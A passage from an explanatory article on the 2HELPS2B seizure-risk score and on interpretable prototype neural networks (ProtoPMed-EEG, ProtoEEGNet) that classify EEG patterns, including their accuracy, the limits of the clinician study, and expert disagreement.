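| S | An earlier seizure | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may themselves be part of a seizure | 2 |

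Struck (2017) gives the risk for each total:

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizures | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

These figures match the formula for turning a linear score into a probability, with a starting value of −3:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{points} - 3)}}$$

It gives 4.7% for zero points. This would explain why The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported the lowest risk as "less than 5%" while the paper lists it as 5%.

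Suppose a patient has had an earlier seizure, and the trace shows regular discharges on one side of the brain that seem to repeat 2.5 times per second. The patient scores three points, for a risk of 50%. A second neurologist measures the gaps between the discharges and gets a rate of only 1.8 per second, which lowers the score to two points and the risk to 27%. Both doctors can see that they disagree about the rate, and they can settle it by measuring again.

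The researchers had developed the score from recordings of varying length, so Struck (2020) ran a validation study to find out how long a recording needed to be. For patients with no points, one hour was enough to bring the remaining risk of seizures below 5%. Patients with one point needed 12 hours, and those with two or more needed at least 24. A hospital can use these results to decide who most needs its monitoring equipment. Doctors have since tried the score for other purposes, and *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines how it relates to recovery and to deaths in hospital.

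### Prototype networks that read the trace

Neural networks can now do part of the neurologist's reading of an EEG. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype network that classifies a 50-second recording as a seizure, one of four other patterns, or "other". One of the four, regular discharges on one side of the brain, is also an entry in 2HELPS2B. The network does not estimate the patient's risk of later seizures.

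Like ProtoPNet, it bases its scores on similarity to prototypes, but each prototype is a complete patient recording that at least 20 experts labelled. Some prototypes mix two patterns, because recordings often fall between categories.

The network was more accurate than an ordinary network for the same task. Its AUC ranged from 0.80 for the "other" category to 0.96 for regular discharges on both sides of the brain. On recordings from a second hospital, its average AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

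Eight medical workers who were not EEG experts also classified 100 recordings twice, once with the network's help and once without. Their accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. But the help was a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's predictions, and no group saw the predictions alone, so the study can't show whether the prototype contributed anything. The workers also agreed with one another more often when they had help, as people would if they all followed the same chart. The researchers had chosen recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the results may differ for the ambiguous recordings that doctors find hardest.

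Barnett and colleagues emphasise that their explanation follows the same steps as the prediction, which is true from the similarity scores onwards. They acknowledge that the earlier steps are not interpretable, so a doctor has to guess how much the spacing or height of the waves affected a similarity score. The two neurologists in the example were arguing about a number that both could measure. A neurologist who disagrees with the network that a trace resembles a prototype has no way to find the step that went wrong.

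However, when 124 human raters labelled the recordings for ProtoPMed-EEG, two raters of the same recording chose the same category only 52% of the time on average. By the working definition, a pattern that experts disagree about this often is a weaker primitive than age or a count of prior offences. A trained network normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same recording. But it would also repeat any systematic mistake in every hospital that used it, whereas different neurologists tend to make different mistakes.

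A second prototype network takes account of this disagreement. *ProtoEEGNet* (2023) detects epileptiform discharges, the "E" in 2HELPS2B, in one-second recordings. Eight specialists voted on each of 16,646 recordings, and the network predicts how many of the eight would say that a discharge is present. From a prediction of five out of eight, a reader can tell that experts would probably disagree, which a plain "yes" would hide.

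The scoring table has no row for five votes out of eight. Suppose a hospital used networks to fill in the entries, and a patient had two definite points and a value of 0.6 for a third entry. Rounding 0.6 up to a full point gives a risk of 50%, adding it unrounded gives 2.6 points and a risk of 40%, and leaving it out gives a risk of 27%. Graded values could also cause leakage, as in the concept bottleneck models.

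Even with rounded values, the hospital would have to recheck the risks. The 27% risk for two points comes from patients whose entries people had filled in. If a network reported discharges more readily than neurologists do, more low-risk patients would reach two points, and the true risk at that score would be below 27%, though the table would be unchanged and still readable.

Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the 2HELPS2B score to 670 recordings from an intensive care unit in Taiwan. The most common risk factor was an earlier seizure, which doctors learn about from the patient's history. A network given only the recording cannot supply this entry in the score.
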